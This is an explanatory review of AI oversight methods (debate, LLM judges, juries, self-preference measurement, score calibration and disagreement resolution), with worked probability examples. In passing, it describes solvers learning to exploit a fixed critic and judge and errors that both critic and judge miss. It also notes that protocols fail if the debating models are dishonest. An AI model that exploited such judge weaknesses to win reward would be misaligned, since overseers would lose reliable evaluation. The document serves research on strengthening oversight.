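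Problem difficulty could well matter. If a solver is right 95% of the time and the judge is reliable, an honest critic can win only 5% of the debates. A critic can win more only by getting the judge to reject correct answers. The DeepMind solver was wrong on about a third of the problems at the start and a quarter at its peak, so its critic had many more real errors to find.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also dominated the game on hard problems when it had no word limit. An experiment that varied both problem difficulty and critique length would show how much each contributes. Until someone runs one, the DeepMind result is best read as evidence that debate training can work when researchers tune the game carefully.

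### Selecting answers instead of training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so some researchers imitate it by generating many answers and keeping those the judge scores highest. This is called best-of-N sampling. If there are 50 answers in a pool and we repeatedly draw n of them with replacement, keeping the highest-scoring one each time, the answer ranked k from the bottom is chosen with probability

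(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 1, every answer has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the chance rises to 18% for the answer the judge scores highest. If that answer is wrong, selection makes it nine times as likely, much as training would.

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies AI oversight, used this method to vary the pressure on the solver and the critic separately. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model judged the results. The main experiments covered 28 questions in programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal mathematics.

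On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, even as the judge accepted more of them. With a critic, selection raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. Giving the solver more thinking tokens did not have the same effect. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal mathematics, a critic helped but a rebuttal reduced accuracy.

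Selecting the most damaging critiques to beat the solver made no measurable difference in any of the three areas compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on both sides getting better at winning, but the researchers tested too few questions to rule out a small benefit.

It also seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with none. The amount of pressure on the solver may explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten answers doesn't give a solver much chance to learn a critic's habits. Best-of-N sampling also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and reuses on the rest. Over a long training run, a fixed critic and a fixed judge together act as another fixed evaluator, and the solver can learn the weaknesses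 of both. Arcadia's setup also differed from DeepMind's in that its judge gave a single-token verdict without reasoning.

### Does sharing weights make the critic blind?

A critic that shares its weights with the solver has the same knowledge and probably many of the same gaps. Jin and colleagues found that models were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when they had written it themselves. Debate training gives the solver a high reward for an error that both the critic and the judge miss, so the error becomes more common.

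The critic's reward pushes the other way, because finding a real error that the judge can verify should win votes. However, training can only reinforce critiques that the model writes. If the critic notices an error 1% of the time and writes eight critiques of the solution, there is about an 8% chance that at least one mentions it. If it never notices the error, training on that solution can't teach it to. The critic that learned from the answer key shows that the model can recognise many errors in solutions by a closely related model, but it doesn't show whether the model misses the errors it is most likely to make itself.

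The DeepMind experiments can't settle this, because the solver and critic always shared weights. The researchers warn that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and note that separate weights would double the memory needed.

The closest comparison comes from a cooperative setting. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to discuss which of two answers about an image people would prefer, and then to write a better one. They compared using one 4-billion-parameter model as both generator and critic with using two copies trained separately.

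| | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy in judging preferences | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| Critic's accuracy in judging preferences | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Gain in the quality of written answers (points) | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Giving the generator and critic separate weights helped, mainly with writing. But most of the rewards depended on human preference labels, and the generator and critic cooperated rather than competed. Using two copies also doubles the number of parameters to train, so the benefit may come partly from size.

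*Tool-R0* (2026) reports a larger effect for a model that invents practice tasks and another that solves them. Average accuracy was 30.4% when the two shared weights, 17.4 points lower than when their weights were separate. The paper attributes the gap to the two roles pulling the same parameters in different directions. The result supports the worry about interference, but it is not evidence about blind spots because a task inventor does not look for errors.

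Separate weights alone may not remove those blind spots either. The two copies in the study by Zou and colleagues started from the same model, so they would have begun with the same gaps in knowledge. In the DeepMind study, the judge also came from the same model family, so both the critic and the judge could miss an error common to the whole family. A reader raised this possibility for untrained critics in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the critic experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The researchers said they planned to test critics from other families.

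A training experiment could separate interference between the roles from inherited blind spots by testing three critics with the same solver and judge. The first critic would share the solver's weights, the second would be a separate copy of the same starting model, and the third would come from another developer and be equally good at checking solutions in general. If the second critic did better than the first, that would point to interference between the roles. If the third then caught more of the solver's errors than the second, but no more of the errors in other models' solutions, the likely reason would be blind spots that the solver and the second critic inherited from their starting model.

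## Do mixed panels, corrected scores or cooperative protocols reduce the bias?

Simple precautions remove little of the bias. Judges favoured their own answers even when the answers carried no model names, and reviewers in a new session still missed most of the planted errors. Researchers have also tried putting several judges on a panel, correcting a judge's scores afterwards, and asking debaters to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win.

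### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). These add up to 0.896, so the panel is right 89.6% of the time. Five such judges would reach 94.2%.

If the three judges always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as each judge alone. Real judges fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. Suppose 15% of the questions mislead all three, and each judge also errs independently on 5.9% of the rest. Each judge is still 80% accurate, but the majority reaches only 84.2%, and adding more judges who are misled by the same questions could not raise it above 85%.

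A panel can also do worse than its best member. If one judge is 90% accurate, two are 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86.8% of the time.

### Different developers, same errors

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how far judges from different developers err together. They compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. The judges applied marking criteria to nine sets of material that people had already rated, including learners' essays and chatbot replies.

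Jev works very differently from the three LLM judges, but they repeated nearly all of its most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 in all. The LLM judges gave the same wrong rating in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. This baseline allows for judges that are harsh in general. The rate changed little when the LLM judges were asked to reason harder (97.2%) or replaced with each developer's more expensive model (94.8%).

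Some of these errors are debatable. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. However, the overlap extends beyond this sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated its answer more often than expected on all seven sets, by 8.6 to 34.2 percentage points.

Panels that took the median rating never reliably beat their most accurate member, because a median can't correct an error that all the judges share. On the learners' essays, people put 36.3% of the ratings in the top two levels, while no judge put more than 4.2% there, so the median was too low as well. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention. If so, adding another developer's model wouldn't help, but better instructions might.

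The comparison puts panels at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the human ratings to identify the best member. A developer without such ratings might pick the worst judge by mistake, and a panel gives some protection against that.

Rao and Callison-Burch also let Jev decide the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to an LLM judge. On seven of the nine sets, this combination matched the best LLM judge at less than half the cost. It added little accuracy because it can improve on the LLM judge only in cases where Jev is confident and right but the LLM judge is wrong. With the cheaper LLM judges, the gain over the best single judge was at most 2.7 points.

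### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Judges that agree may all be right, or they may all be making the same mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| Criterion | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Many models and many people, averaged |
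|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

On the last two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but agreed much less with people. The final column estimates what would remain if averaging removed all individual noise. It comes from a standard formula,

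r(model, person) / √[r(model, model) × r(person, person)],

and would be 1 if models and people were judging the same thing. Task quality, the criterion with the most checkable requirements, comes closest.

Larger panels help up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, a single model's scores had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two human raters, according to the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report. Averaging five models raised this to 0.38, and they estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would reach about 0.40. The third human rater reached 0.43. On hallucinations, the gap between the estimated limit (0.43) and the human figure (0.44) is small enough that it may be chance. On task quality, two models were enough to beat one person. But a single human rater is noisy and therefore easy to match, and the table's last column suggests that a real difference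 remains.

Family preference doesn't seem to explain the difference. On a second benchmark, about community health, judges rated models from their own family no more favourably than other judges did. The three most similar pairs of judges on that benchmark were each made up of models from different developers, so a panel drawn from several companies isn't necessarily diverse.

### Advocates and a jury

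*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) used GPT-4-Turbo for every role in a mock court. In the shorter version, each of two answers has three advocates, a judge scores their combined defences, and five jurors read the transcript and vote. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. A longer version has one advocate per answer and several rounds of argument.

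On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with human preferences 72.5% of the time. One version of D3 reached 85.1% with about 3.6 times as many tokens, and a longer version reached 86.3% with about 5.5 times as many. Harrasse and colleagues then varied the jury in the shorter version.

| Jury | Agreement with people | Same verdict after answers swap places |
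|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

The first row matches the result for a single judge that read no arguments. Either the advocates' arguments made no difference to the result with one juror, or the researchers reused the earlier result. In both cases, the table doesn't show that debate contributed to the gain.

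Harrasse and colleagues say that the larger jury reduced correlated errors, but a majority vote among five copies of one model can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. It can only average out verdicts that vary from run to run, and the reported gain of 8.8 points is surprisingly large even for that. When a single juror changes 18.3% of its verdicts after the answers swap places, a majority of five can gain at most about 9.4 points, and only if nearly all the inconsistent verdicts are on questions that the juror usually gets right.

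The personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and role play, but only 0.5 on coding, maths and factual questions. A persona can change what a juror focuses on, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

### Measuring and reducing self-preference

To measure self-preference without human labels, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers, in both orders. The measure is

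self-preference = P(own answer chosen in both orders) − P(a designated third-party answer chosen in both orders),

where the second term comes from pairs that the judge didn't write. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the highest value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it seemed to favour other models' answers. Eight models had significant self-preference and nine had a significant preference for others.

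These results are more mixed than those of the medical and image studies, where every judge favoured itself. Part of the reason may be that they depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini score as equal. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by a median of 0.38 points, more than the margin for calling two answers equal. If they underrate one model's answers, that model will look biased when it picks its own.

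Subtracting the second term, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot remove general preferences for length or style, although they also say it does. Each third-party pair appears twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the term equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a stable verdict. Subtracting it corrects for judges that follow position, but a judge that writes and prefers long answers will still appear to favor its own answers.

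One remedy makes the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices decides. This is meant to stop a familiar style from settling the whole comparison. In four models with high self-preference, it reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat accounted for much of this with a drop of 69.9%, which still left its score at about 0.09. The other three must have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Asking the judge for an explanation before the verdict didn't help consistently and sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

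The models could still pick out clearly better answers under the new procedure. But separate choices don't help a judge that shares the author's mistake, since it will choose the wrong answer on accuracy too. The study also didn't distinguish self-preference from family preference.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, a paper from the AAAI conference, adjust how much each verdict counts. They start from Elo ratings. After a comparison, the rating of model i changes by

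K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With the usual K of 32, beating an equally rated model adds 16 points. A small neural network looks at how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer. It then chooses a new K and replaces the win with a fraction. If it chose K = 10 and a result of 0.6, the same win would add only one point.

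The network learns without human labels. Its training target is the average of all the judges' original ratings, so it learns corrections that bring each judge closer to the group. Ten models judged one another on 100 new prompts with these results:

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, each judge separately | 194 | 0.65 |
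| Full correction | 71 | 0.81 |
| Correction without information about the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |

The last row gives the clearest reason in these studies not to treat agreement among judges as accuracy. The judges agreed with one another even more than under the full correction, but they agreed with people less than with no correction.

Averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, better than the full correction. The correction could still be useful when a developer trains the network once and can later run only one judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as favoring long answers, their method may reinforce it.

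### Calibrating on labelled answers

With some human labels, a developer can correct a judge's average scores directly. If a judge accepts a share A of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is

(A − FA) / (1 − FR − FA),

where FA and FR are the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for that model.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones from its own developer's model, but 70% and 16% from a competitor's. If both models are right 60% of the time, the judge accepts 70% of the first model's answers and 48.4% of the second's. The formula recovers 60% for both when it uses each model's own rates. If the developer instead averages the error rates over the two models, the corrected scores are 81% and 39%, which widens the false gap. The developer therefore has to measure the rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

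This correction requires many labelled answers. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the corrected figure for the first model has a margin of error of about 10 points. A random sample of 200 labelled answers would measure a model's accuracy to within about 7 points without a judge. Calibration is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the rates on many later answers. It also corrects only the average, so errors in individual verdicts, which set the reward in training, remain.

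Graded scores have a similar limit, because adding a constant to a judge's scores or stretching their scale can correct for the judge's harshness but can't change which answers it ranks higher. Mukherjee and colleagues found that rescaling a trained judge to match human ratings never did as well as showing a judge examples that people had rated. Even with examples, their best judge reached a correlation of only 0.18 with human ratings, and they tried this with just one model.

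### Resolving the disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the two sides change their minds. Two strong models first answer a question independently. After reading each other's arguments, each identifies the premise or step on which they disagree (the crux) and decides whether to keep its answer or switch to the other model's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

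In debate, the comparison condition, each model defended its first answer for all five turns. In another condition, double consultancy, the two models argued for their answers without seeing each other's arguments. The 620 questions came from three expert-level question sets, and the researchers kept only those on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and the table gives their average accuracy.

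| Strong models | Better model's own answers | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. But debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%. For GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better with two separate consultants. On average, they would also have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger model's answer in each pair, although a judge may not know which model is stronger.

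Under the new protocol, the two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The protocol avoids the judge's biases mostly by leaving the decision to the models being judged.

That is risky if they agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Judging by the reported accuracies, this happened on about 35% of the questions. One model always started with the right answer, so in each trap it had given that answer up. Nikeghbal and colleagues found the same weakness when they showed models arguments for wrong answers.

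GLM-4.6 seems to have been almost equally confident when it was right and when it was wrong, so its stated confidence gave little guidance on who should concede. Jiang and colleagues report that the models' confidence was well calibrated when they kept or adopted right answers and poorly calibrated when they kept or adopted wrong ones, but a model that always said "high" would produce the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" as 75%, so such a model would have a squared error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6's squared errors were about 0.07 and 0.54.

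The advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the strong models, the advantage was 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups of judges. Carro and colleagues' human judges also improved after debates, whatever general belief they started with. Replacing debate therefore makes most sense when the judge can't follow the arguments.

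Two models that start with the same wrong answer have no disagreement to resolve, and the experiment left such questions out. It also didn't involve training. A developer who rewarded models just for agreeing would encourage them to concede quickly, whether or not the other side was right. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and say that their protocol is as vulnerable as debate if the models are dishonest.

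### What to measure before relying on a judge

The most informative check is to measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, separately for each model it will evaluate. This requires answers that people or a reliable test have marked, and the errors from each model should be about equally hard to detect. Small samples can reveal only large differences. If a judge accepts about 30% of wrong answers and the sample has 100 wrong answers per model, the difference between two models has to exceed about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 400 per model, about 6 points is enough.

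When the judge compares pairs, an evaluator should show every test pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. Repeating some pairs in the same order shows how often verdicts change without a swap. If swapping changes 15% of verdicts and repetition changes 10%, order accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

A second judge with different training can also help. How much it helps depends on how often both judges accept the same wrong answer, and their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of that. Suppose two judges each make 20 mistakes on 100 answers, and 12 of those mistakes are the same. People who review only the cases where the judges disagree will find eight of the first judge's mistakes and miss the other 12. They also need to review a random sample of the cases where the judges agree.

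These figures can all go out of date, especially when the judge supplies a training reward. The solver can learn to exploit the judge, as in Wang's experiments, so a developer would have to keep labelling new answers throughout training.
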